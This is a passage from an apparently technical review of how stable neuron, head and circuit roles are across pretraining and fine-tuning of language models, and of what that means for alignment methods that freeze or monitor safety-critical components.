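The researchers also rotated parts of two layers without changing what the network computed, then ran RL. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high elsewhere. They take this as evidence that the model's structure determines where the changes fall. But a rotation also gives every weight in the matrix a new value, which changes which weights are small enough for updates to survive rounding, so we would expect the same result from rounding. Either way, a list of changed weights depends on the choice of coordinates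 and may not describe anything about the function the network computes.

Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates themselves and found that separate RL runs did not converge on shared directions, whereas SFT runs did. The overlap between the sets of changed weights therefore shows where training makes visible changes, but very little about what the model learns.

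### Why an unchanged weight can have a new role

If RL left 90% of the weights alone, one might expect it to leave most neurons alone too. It wouldn't, because the changes reach almost every matrix and each neuron has thousands of weights. Suppose training changed just 1% of the weights, at random positions. The chance that a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights would keep all of them is

0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

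Real changes come in bands, so some neurons will escape, but a sparse update doesn't divide the network into changed and unchanged neurons.

Small changes to many weights can also add up. Suppose all 4,096 inputs to a neuron are either 1 or −1, and its weights are all either 0.01 or −0.01 with random signs. Its total input will typically be about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. Suppose fine-tuning then changes a tenth of the weights by 0.0005 each, in whichever direction raises the total for a harmful request. The total rises by about 0.2, nearly a third of its typical size, although 90% of the weights are the same. At a learning rate of 0.000001, each changed weight would need about 500 steps in the same direction.

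Even a neuron that kept every one of its weights would still be exposed to the input drift that Peng and colleagues describe.

The total size of the weight changes also predicts behaviour poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and measured how much it forgot about images of clothing. The total change in the weights explained only 34% of the variation in forgetting, and two finer measures explained 58%. The KL divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after training, measured on the new task, explained 96%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Forgetting was sometimes absent after large weight changes and sometimes present after small ones.

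### Neuron rankings through the stages of post-training

The second kind of stability is closer to what alignment methods need. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed the importance of individual neurons through successive checkpoints of open models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers scored each neuron by

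importance = √( Σ (p · a)² ) · ‖w‖

where a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the weight that the router gives to its expert, w is the vector that the neuron writes, and the sum runs over all tokens in a set of texts. A neuron scores highly if it often makes a large contribution to the layer's output.

They then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. This is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. From the base model to the SFT model, the median correlation for neurons was 0.97 in the OLMoE family and 0.85 in the Instella family. The ranking of whole experts changed less, with correlations of 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Instella. In both families, the correlations for later stages, including DPO, were above 0.99 for both neurons and experts.

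SFT changed the importance ranking of Instella's neurons more than either of the two training stages just before it. The few changes after SFT were barely consistent across texts, so many of them may be noise. This suggests that a developer who plans to use DPO should measure neuron importance on the SFT model rather than the base model. These results also fit the evidence on weights, since stages with small learning rates can do little to change the ranking.

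However, the score measures only the size of a neuron's contribution, so a neuron could go from promoting refusals to suppressing them without any change in its score. The connection scores of Wang and colleagues have the same limitation. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with no separate category for harmful requests, so a neuron that matters only for refusals would have had little influence on the results.

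The correlation also covers every neuron in a layer, and most of them rank far below the top. Zhou and colleagues tested how reproducible the top of the ranking is by scoring an unchanged model on two samples of text from the same domain. Across six models, the top 1% of neurons overlapped by only 51–68%, though this was far above the 8–13% overlap between different domains. The comparison between checkpoints used the same texts each time, so this noise didn't affect it, but the noise would affect a developer who made a new list with new prompts.

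### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied a much smaller group of neurons, which they associate with hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a chat model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to recognise the wrong answers from how much each neuron contributed, with a penalty that made it ignore nearly all neurons. The remaining neurons, which they call H-Neurons, made up between one in 100,000 and one in 3,000 of the total.

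These neurons matter for alignment because amplifying their activations generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. Reducing the activations generally had the opposite effect, though not for every combination of model and strength.

To test whether H-Neurons arose before instruction tuning, the researchers applied each classifier to the corresponding base model without retraining it. The classifiers performed better than chance in all six models. The researchers then measured how much the direction of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights changed between the base and chat models, and ranked the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). H-Neurons had an average rank of 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, compared with an expected 0.5 for a random group.

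The evidence of low drift is therefore strong in Mistral-Small and modest in the other models. Even in Mistral-Small, the average covers only perhaps a dozen neurons. Ranks are also relative, so a neuron can be among the least changed even if all the neurons in the model changed substantially.

The reused classifier is better evidence about function because it shows that these neurons already carried information about wrong answers in the base model, much as the old probes for harmful requests kept working on fine-tuned models. But the researchers selected the neurons only in the chat models. A search in the base model might have found many of the same neurons, or a largely different set that predicted errors even better. A developer starts with a list of neurons from the earlier model, and neither test shows how many of them would stay important after fine-tuning. The tests also don't show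 whether amplifying the neurons would have had the same effect before instruction tuning.

### How a stable ranking can give an unstable list

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found that in each of two small models, the base and instruct versions shared only 8–29% of their top-ranked neurons, although these neurons were concentrated in similar layers. They ranked the neurons using just eight prompts of each kind and reported no noise floor.

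This result is compatible with the correlations of 0.85 and 0.97, because a correlation describes the whole ranking, while each of these lists contained only 200 neurons, or roughly the top 0.1%. A small change in score can easily move a neuron on or off such a list.

Suppose that the scores before and after training, measured in standard deviations from the average, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The cut-off for the top 0.1% is then 3.09. A neuron that scored x before training has an expected score of ρx afterwards, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

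At a correlation of 0.85, a neuron that started exactly at the cut-off of 3.09 has an expected final score of 2.63, with a standard deviation of 0.53, so it has only a 19% chance of finishing above the cut-off. A neuron that started at 4 has a 72% chance, but such neurons are rare. About two-thirds of the top 0.1% start below 3.4, close to the cut-off.

Averaging this chance over the whole list gives the share that survives:

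share = P(new score > 3.09, given old score > 3.09)

| Correlation | Still in the top 0.1% | Still in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 26% | 72% |
| 0.85 | 34% | 83% |
| 0.97 | 68% | over 99% |
| 0.998 | 92% | over 99% |

So only about a third of the list would stay the same at the correlation measured in Instella, and about two-thirds at the correlation measured in OLMoE. The overlap of 8–29% is lower than either, but about a hundred times what two random lists would share.

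Measurement noise could account for the rest. Suppose that two rankings of the neurons in the same unchanged model, made with different small sets of prompts, had a correlation of 0.8. Their top lists would share only 26% of their neurons. If the true correlation between the base and instruct models' rankings was 0.85, the same noise would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the top lists would share about 15%. Fine-tuning that reordered the neurons only moderately might therefore produce an overlap of 8–29%, but so could a much larger change, and only a repeat measurement could distinguish the two.

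The calculation shows that the results can be reconciled this way, but not that this is the actual explanation. Real importance scores often include a few values more extreme than a normal distribution would predict, and neurons with those scores would be harder to displace. The studies also used different rankings. Herring and colleagues ranked neurons by how differently each responds to two kinds of prompt, while Zhou and colleagues ranked them by the size of their contribution. Fine-tuning could easily affect one ranking more than the other.

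The similar distribution across layers is less surprising. If neurons in the last layers tend to have larger activations, and so larger differences between prompts, most neurons on the list will come from those layers even if the specific neurons change. Knowing that the important neurons are still in the last layers doesn't help a method that has to choose which ones to freeze.

The right-hand column of the table shows that most neurons that drop out of the top 0.1% don't fall far, so freezing more neurons could partly solve the problem. The same percentages apply in reverse. At a correlation of 0.85, a developer who froze the top 1% before training would cover 83% of the neurons in the top 0.1% afterwards, compared with 34% if they froze only the top 0.1%. At 0.97, freezing the top 1% would cover nearly all of them. But this means freezing ten times as many neurons, which leaves less of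 the network free to learn the new task.

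## When roles are set: critical periods and turnover during pretraining

Research on critical periods seems to offer a general reason for roles to settle before fine-tuning begins. Such a reason would make a list of important neurons easier to trust. In biology, a critical period is a stage of early development when a temporary problem does permanent harm. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes during this period permanently damages its sight. Similarly, a disturbance early in a neural network's training can leave damage that later training does not repair.

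Applied to network components, the argument is:

1. Early training gives a network a structure that later training adjusts but does not replace.
2. That structure includes which components do what.
3. Alignment fine-tuning starts long after this early stage.
4. Therefore, components should keep their roles during fine-tuning.

The third premise holds for any large language model, since pretraining makes up most of its training. The first two need separate tests, because a network's components could swap roles while its overall structure stayed the same.

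### The blurred-image experiment

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier on small photographs. For the first part of training, they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 more epochs (passes through the data), the same number used for a network trained only on sharp images.

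If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off.

Networks recovered fully from some other disturbances, such as training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, so the damage from blurring can't come just from lost training time. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images contain no fine detail.

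Teaching a language model to refuse seems more like changing the labels than blurring the images, since the model already interprets the request correctly and has to learn a different response. If so, late training can still change whether a network refuses.

### Fisher information

To see what had changed inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured its Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the output is to the weights. If the weights move by a small amount δw, the output probabilities change by a KL divergence of about

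½ δw · F δw

where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is too large to compute in full, so they used its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here x is an image, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and the gradient is with respect to the weights.

In normal training, the trace rose sharply and then fell once accuracy began to level off. The network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. With sharp images, most of the information was in the middle layers, but blurred images shifted it towards the top layers. If the blur was removed early, the information could move back, but after the critical period each layer's share stayed roughly constant. The researchers conclude that the strong connections formed in the first few epochs "do not appear to change" with more training.

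This is the closest the experiment comes to supporting the second premise, but a layer's total doesn't show how it is divided among the units. In the network with two hidden units, if the output has normally distributed error with variance 1, the trace for the weights into unit i is vᵢ² times the average of ‖x‖². Rotating the units doesn't change the length of v, so the layer's total is the same at every angle. But after a 90-degree rotation, all of it has moved from the weights into unit 1 to those into unit 2.

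Fisher information is also an imperfect guide to the role of a single component. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, computed it for all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at 154 pretraining checkpoints. They compared it with the effect of intervening on each component in a bracket-matching task. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this came from a trend shared across the whole model.

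### Competition between pathways

Why would early training matter so much? Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found an explanation in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two pathways, a and b, each a chain of D weight matrices with no nonlinearity, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the task requires a feature of strength s, and the pathways currently supply kₐ and k_b of it. If the layers start out balanced, their equations reduce to

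growth rate of kₐ = D · kₐ^(2 − 2/D) · (s − kₐ − k_b)

up to a constant, and the same holds for k_b. The last factor is the part of the feature that neither pathway supplies yet. The middle factor speeds up whichever pathway is ahead, and it does so more strongly in deeper networks.

For example, let s be 1, and let pathway a start at 0.02 and pathway b at 0.01. Solving the equations gives these final shares:

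| Weight matrices in each pathway | Pathway a | Pathway b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

The head start hardly matters with one matrix, but with four, pathway a learns nearly the whole feature. Blocking one pathway early gives the other this kind of head start.

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with four layers in each pathway. When they blocked pathway b for the first 150 epochs, pathway a learned every feature. Blocking it for 150 epochs starting at epoch 400 affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and blocking it starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect. The network as a whole learned the same function each time, but early training determined which pathway carried a feature. This result supports the second premise much better than a measure of final accuracy does.

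But the roles settle in this model for a reason that may not apply to a language model. Once kₐ + k_b equals s, no error remains, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. Any other split that adds up to s would work equally well, so nothing would restore the old split if something disturbed it. The researchers trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise from sampling small batches. Language model pretraining has that noise, and there are always other things to learn.

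More data can also remove the effect of early training. In another experiment, deep linear networks were trained on one matrix, then on filling in the missing entries of a simpler 100 by 100 matrix. Long training on the first matrix made the final result worse when there were 2,000 known entries, but had no lasting effect when there were 3,000 or 4,000.

An earlier study by the same researchers looked at individual units in a nonlinear network. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, fed the two halves of each image into separate pathways and blurred one half early in training. They then measured what each unit near the output responds to:

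relative source variance = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V_A is how much the unit's activation varies when only half A changes, and V_B is the same for half B. A score of 1 means that the unit responds only to A, and −1 only to B. After a long enough blur, the units responded only to the half that had always been sharp, even after 180 epochs of normal training. So early training can have a lasting effect on what units respond to. The researchers report the distribution of scores over all units, though, which can't show whether units that respond to the same half exchanged more specific roles.

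### Dating the end of the period

To rely on critical periods, a developer would need to know when one ends. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) define the end as the epoch after which resource-intensive training methods bring little further benefit. They tested this with data augmentation, training an image classifier for 200 epochs with three altered copies of each training image. They then repeated the run many times, reducing the three copies to one at a different epoch each time. Reducing them at epoch 24 gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all three throughout.

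Their method finds this point in a single run. It tracks the cosine distance between the current weights and the initial random ones, and fits a line to each window of five epochs. The period ends when the line's slope falls below 45 degrees, with the axes scaled by their maximum values. This rule also gave epoch 24. In tests on five image datasets, the method cut training time by 49% to 66% and changed accuracy by −2.4 to +1.0 percentage points.

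The method saves computation, but it provides little evidence that anything in the network has become fixed. If the scaling uses the values at the end of the run, a slope of 45 degrees means that the distance is growing at its average rate. Any curve that rises quickly and then levels off has such a point. The weights also keep moving away from their starting values after that point, but more slowly.

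### A low learning rate can look like a closed period

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found the same lasting damage. In the standard schedule, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% every epoch. By epoch 100 it is about 0.005, so a network that sees blurred images until then starts learning from sharp ones at about a twentieth of the initial rate. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 after the blur, the network recovered almost completely. Resetting it to a rate lower than the schedule had reached made the damage worse.

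Achille and colleagues had already found a critical period even with a constant learning rate, and concluded that a falling rate could not be the cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, 50 times lower than the starting rate in their main experiment. Both results make sense if recovery depends on how large the rate is after the disturbance, whether or not it has fallen.

Later training may be able to replace early structure, but fine-tuning may rarely do so because it takes such small steps. Stability would then depend on how the model is trained rather than how long it has already been trained, so a developer would have to check the learning rate.

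### Language models that forget their first language

These critical-period experiments all used image classifiers or simplified models. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) looked for critical periods in two types of small transformer, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Some models trained on German or Finnish for six epochs and then on English for six, while others trained on both languages from the start. People usually learn a second language less well if they start late, but they rarely lose a first language learned through childhood.

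The models showed neither pattern. Models that started English late ended up at least as good at it as those that learned both languages together, but they lost most of their first language soon after training on it stopped. Training for 48 epochs on each language, to give the weights more time to settle, did not prevent the loss.

Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a critical period only by adding a constraint called elastic weight consolidation. While the model learns the second language, it minimises

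loss on the second language + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the first language, Fᵢ is its Fisher information and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered for the first language therefore become expensive to change. With a strong penalty, the models kept their first language but learned almost no English.

The penalty resembles the alignment methods that anchor directions or freeze components. If pretraining ended a critical period on its own, developers would have less need for such methods. The sharp rise in successful attacks after ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that refusals are not firmly fixed.

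These results are limited evidence about roles. Constantinescu and colleagues measured language skills without examining components, and a model can lose a skill when later layers stop using components that still work. They also started the second language with a new optimiser, which may have raised the learning rate again. Some early structure can also survive the loss of a skill. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found traces of a forgotten first language in speech models, concentrated in their low-level representations. This fits the blur experiment, where the lasting damage also began with low-level detail. Refusal, however, seems to depend much more on the middle and later layers.

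### Neurons that keep changing in a code model

Ji and colleagues followed whole heads and MLPs through pretraining, while Wilam followed individual neurons across 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with the learning rate held constant. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" or the function "len", the carrier set is the 5% of neurons that respond most to it. Turnover is the share of those neurons that have left the set by a later checkpoint.

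The model learned the constructs quickly. For 16 of them, Wilam could measure the loss at places where the grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". After the first 4% of training, none of the 24 measurements were falling, 20 were flat and four were rising.

The carrier sets never settled. Near the end of training, about 46% of a typical set dropped out over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, compared with a noise floor of 16%. Wilam tested whether the analysis could detect settling by inserting artificial cases into the data. The analysis detected over 99% of the cases where a set abruptly stopped changing, and nearly all of those where it settled gradually by 500 billion tokens. It could not detect gradual settling that began much later, so the sets might have been approaching stability near the end.

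The model still depended on whichever neurons were on the list at the time. Removing a current carrier set raised the loss more than removing a random set of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of pretraining. An increase of 0.40 nats means the probability of the right token falls by about a third.

Removing an old set had much less effect. For 14 constructs, Wilam removed the set found at 84 billion tokens, the 4% mark, from the final model. This raised the loss by a median of only 0.14 nats more than removing a random set did (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42). The interval includes zero, so the old sets may have been no more important than random neurons, but they may also have kept some of their function, since removing them had a larger effect than removing a random set for 10 of the 14 constructs. Their effect was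 clearly smaller than that of the current sets, by a median of 0.28 nats.

A developer who froze the old neurons to protect one of these skills would have protected mostly the wrong neurons. Neither the model's behaviour nor a refitted probe would have revealed this. At three checkpoints, probes identified the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%.

### Neurons that leave and come back

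The turnover was not completely random. Neurons left a carrier set 18 million times and later returned in 57% of those cases. Among comparable neurons outside the set at the same moment, only 17% joined it later. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or fewer. Yet no earlier set came back as a whole. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with a changing sample of them doing so at any one time.

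Freezing a longer list would protect more of the pool but help only partly, because just a third of the neurons that left the top 5% were still in the top 10%. Shorter lists were no more stable, since the top 1% changed at almost the same rate as the top 5%, relative to the most each could have changed.

One possible cause is noise in the gradients, which can push weights in directions that don't affect the loss. The model with two pathways has such a direction, since every split that adds up to s gives the same output. This theory predicts less turnover for constructs that appear often in the training data, but Wilam found no such relationship. Wilam also measured how far the weights of one layer had moved. If every step were independent, D steps at a learning rate η would move a weight by about

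η · √D

Late in training, the weights moved only 30% as far as this over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Successive steps must have partly cancelled out, as if something kept the weights within a limited region. Wilam thinks the best explanation is that many different sets of neurons can implement the same function, and that training moves among them. But the data come from a single training run and can't establish the cause.

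Over gaps of 50,000 to 100,000 steps, turnover fell from 53 to 35 percentage points above the noise floor while the learning rate stayed constant. OpenCoder's developers also trained a separate branch of the model with a decaying learning rate, from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, and turnover there slowed for all 169 constructs. This second result would be the most useful for predicting what happens in fine-tuning, but the mix of training data changed at the same time as the learning rate, and either change could have caused the slowing. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one.

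It is also unclear how far the results apply to other models. Wilam cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter language model in which the top 1% of neurons for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between distant checkpoints. In another study Wilam cites, over 80% of the neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2 persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps.

### Heads that change after accuracy settles

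Attention heads can also change roles after a model has learned a task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Pythia-1B's accuracy on the test pairs was 99.0% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end.

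At step 2,000, heads 7 and 2 of layer 15 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important and remained so until the end of training. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

The neurons were more stable than the heads. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons with at least half of the maximum effect in two tests. One replaced the neurons' activations with averages, and the other swapped them between the singular and plural versions of a sentence. In Pythia-1B, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end. But their connections had changed, and many that first worked with head 7 of layer 15 later worked with head 7 of layer 13.

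The apparent conflict with Wilam may come from how the two studies selected neurons. Yao and colleagues chose a few dozen by their estimated effect on the answer, while Wilam chose 7,373 by how strongly they respond. Neurons with a large effect on a behaviour may well be more stable than neurons that merely respond to it. The models and tasks also differed, so testing this would require selecting neurons both ways in the same model.

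Stability can also depend on how smoothly training goes. In two of the ten smaller models, the training loss spiked late in pretraining, and the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply again at the same points.

A component can take on its role suddenly. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced one head of Pythia-160M backwards through training. In the finished model, this head matters for choosing between two names in a sentence. The share of its attention on the second mention of a name rose from under 1% at step 2,000 to 85% by step 3,000, and was 93% in the finished model. A search for important heads at step 2,000 would almost certainly have missed it.

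### The same algorithm with different heads

A network can keep the same method for a task even as different components take over carrying it out. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) tracked circuits for four tasks over 300 billion training tokens in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

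In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that role near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took it up. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

To test whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers divided the name task into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from that name, and a third group writes the answer. At each checkpoint they tested, the researchers identified the heads of each type again and used path patching to measure how much each step contributed. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not change sharply when individual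 heads gained or lost a role.

This is good evidence for a stable algorithm in one simple task, but it gives developers little reason to rely on an old list of heads. The algorithm appeared stable because the researchers searched for the heads again each time. Larger models generally had steadier circuits, which is encouraging for chat models, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" sometimes changed substantially even late in training. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning.

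### What carries over to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining and usually has a much lower learning rate, so it should cause much less of the random drift that may underlie Wilam's results. A rough calculation shows how much less. Since each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, the total distance depends on whether the steps are independent or all point the same way. For 1,000 steps:

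| Training | Learning rate | Independent steps | All in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OpenCoder | 0.0003 | 0.0095 | 0.3 |
| SFT, example | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| RL, example | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

In the layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved by about 0.005 to 0.006 over 1,000 steps. Around the 4% mark, turnover over the same number of steps was 19 percentage points above the noise floor. Random drift would move the weights less than a tenth as far during SFT, and less than a hundredth as far during RL. If turnover depends mainly on how far the weights move, random drift alone should cause very little of it in fine-tuning.

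But fine-tuning doesn't move weights only at random, and if the gradients kept pointing the same way, SFT could move a weight as far as 1,000 steps of pretraining did. This is most likely for weights that affect the behaviour the developer is trying to change. In Wilam's model, the constructs had long stopped improving when their neurons changed, whereas alignment fine-tuning often targets refusal, which puts direct pressure on the components behind it to change. A turnover rate from pretraining therefore can't be used as an upper limit for fine-tuning.

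Studies of fine-tuning have measured both small and large changes. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance ranking of neurons changed only moderately during SFT in the models they studied, while Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction drifted most in the first epoch. Heads can also become less reliable indicators of behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined models that give in to a hint pointing to a particular answer, using 15 checkpoints of five models. When the researchers picked the head that paid most attention to the hint at each checkpoint, its attention had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model gave in. When they picked the head once, in the pretrained model, and kept it for the later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47.

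## Predicting or re-measuring roles during fine-tuning

A developer who expects a list of important components to go out of date can try to predict the final list before training or re-measure the components during training.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five tasks while training only 800 of its weight matrices, such as one head's query matrix. Choosing the 800 from a circuit found before training worked better than training everything, but no better than choosing at random. For arithmetic, they also used the circuit from an already fine-tuned model to choose which matrices to train in the original model. This worked substantially better, but it requires a full training run first to find out what to train.

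### Predicting the final list from a short trial run

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues, who also worked on the earlier study, try to predict the final list without that first run:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a random 1% of the training data, for one epoch, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This changes the weights by a small amount Δθ.
2. They use attribution patching to give each component a score E(θ) in the original model, and estimate how the trial run changes that score:

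E(θ + Δθ) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · Δθ

Here S is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, so it measures how fast the score changes as the weights change.

3. Full training goes further than the trial, so they multiply Δθ by a number K and average the gradient at the two ends of the longer step:

E(final) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

4. They repeat this for ten random values of K, average the results and rank the components.

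Suppose component A's score is w², where w is a single weight that starts at 0.1, and component B's score is 0.2. The trial run raises w to 0.11 and leaves B alone. A's score is 0.01 before the trial and about 0.012 after it, so B looks far more important both times. With K = 50, the change of 0.01 in w becomes 0.5. The slope of A's score, 2w, rises from 0.2 to 1.2, so the predicted score is

0.01 + ½ (0.2 + 1.2) × 0.5 = 0.36

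and A overtakes B. If training really does take w to 0.6, this prediction is exactly right.

The researchers used the ranking either to train only the top 20% of individual weights, which they call neurons, or to give larger LoRA adapters to higher-ranked whole weight matrices.

### How far the lists differ, and what prediction gains

Chen and colleagues compared the 50 most important components before training with the 50 most important after ordinary full fine-tuning on four simple language tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Only 18–26% of the final top 50 had been on the original list. The predicted lists were clearly better, containing 28–36% of the final top 50, but most of the predicted components were still wrong.

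Two random lists of matrices would share only about 1%, so even the original lists were much better than chance. But the researchers don't report how much two lists from the same fully trained model would overlap. If those lists shared only half their components, an overlap of 20% would indicate much less change than it seems to.

Accuracy increased much more than overlap did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Mistral-7B on two- to five-digit arithmetic and on true-or-false logic.

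| What guided the training | Arithmetic, 20% of weights | Arithmetic, LoRA | Logic, 20% of weights | Logic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 15.7 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 99.7 |
| Random choice | 43.8 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 99.6 |
| Scores in the original model | 55.8 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 99.8 |
| Scores after the trial run | 87.2 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Predicted scores | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

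Using predicted scores instead of the original ones improved arithmetic results by 43 points when training individual weights and by 16.5 points with LoRA. On language understanding, the gain was only about one point, and two of the paper's tables give results for the predicted scores that differ by exactly 10 points.

As the researchers raised the arithmetic problems to seven digits or six operations, accuracy fell steeply with the original scores and the trial run's scores but held up well with the predicted scores. On problems with five or six operations, their method also outperformed published alternatives in models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, although finding the components took much longer in the larger models.

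Better knowledge of the final components can't explain most of these gains. Scoring the components after the trial run captured most of the improvement on arithmetic, but on the four language tasks those lists matched the final model no better than the original lists did. The baseline, training all the weights, is also weak. It got only 15.7% of the arithmetic questions right, while guessing among the seven options would get 14%. CircuitLoRA, a rival method that doesn't predict future scores, reached 98.6% on the same problems.

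### Does the first direction of training predict its end?

The extrapolation assumes that training continues roughly as it began. In the example with components A and B, if w rose at first but then fell, ending at −0.2, A's final score would be 0.04 instead of 0.36, and B would still be more important than A.

A rough calculation suggests that the method doesn't get close to the final weights. Full fine-tuning makes three passes over all the data, so with equal batch sizes it takes about 300 times as many steps as the trial. With an optimiser like Adam, each step is also about 100 times as large. The full run would move the weights about 30,000 times as far as the trial if every step pointed the same way, and about 1,700 times as far if the steps were independent. Yet the best values of K were between 10 and 80 for tasks the model initially failed, and below 10 for tasks it could already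 do fairly well.

The method is probably better understood as ranking components by how strongly the first updates affect their scores. For the components Chen and colleagues examined, the extrapolated change was at least ten times as large as the original score, so it almost entirely determined the ranking. The ranking is useful for deciding which components to train, but it is weaker evidence about which ones will have the role at the end of fine-tuning.

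Choosing K is also harder for a new task. The researchers found the best ranges by comparing their predictions with a fully fine-tuned model, which a developer wouldn't have yet. They also trained a probe to choose K from the model's activations, but training it required the same comparison. But accuracy didn't depend much on K. On the logic task, the model got 98.8% right with a K of 15, chosen by a probe on the first layer, and 99.7% right with a K of 67, chosen by a probe on the middle layer.

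There is some direct evidence that circuits don't change steadily in one direction during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracked how far a circuit for copying repeated text moved from its original form over ten epochs. The distance was 1.25 after one epoch, peaked at 1.65 after three and ended at 1.35. The circuit seems to have moved away and then partly returned, although noisier measurements in the early epochs could have inflated the peak. Accuracy also fell from 45% to zero before recovering to 88%, so this run may have been unusually disruptive.

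For refusals, the first direction may be more informative. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that the activation changes caused by training on the first token of a refusal explained the final refusal direction in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. This is one small model, and explaining a direction afterwards is easier than predicting it. But the prediction method would also be easiest to apply to the first token, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on tasks with one-token answers. They leave RL for future work. In RL, the model's own answers change as it learns, so a sample taken at the start may not represent the later data.

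### Refreshing the list every few hundred steps

Re-measuring roles doesn't require predicting the path of training. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) makes a new list of safety-critical neurons every 200 steps while fine-tuning a chat model for another task. Like NeST, it uses a probe at each layer to choose the neurons. NeuronGuard fits its probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign prompts, then lists the 5% of neurons with the largest weights towards "harmful".

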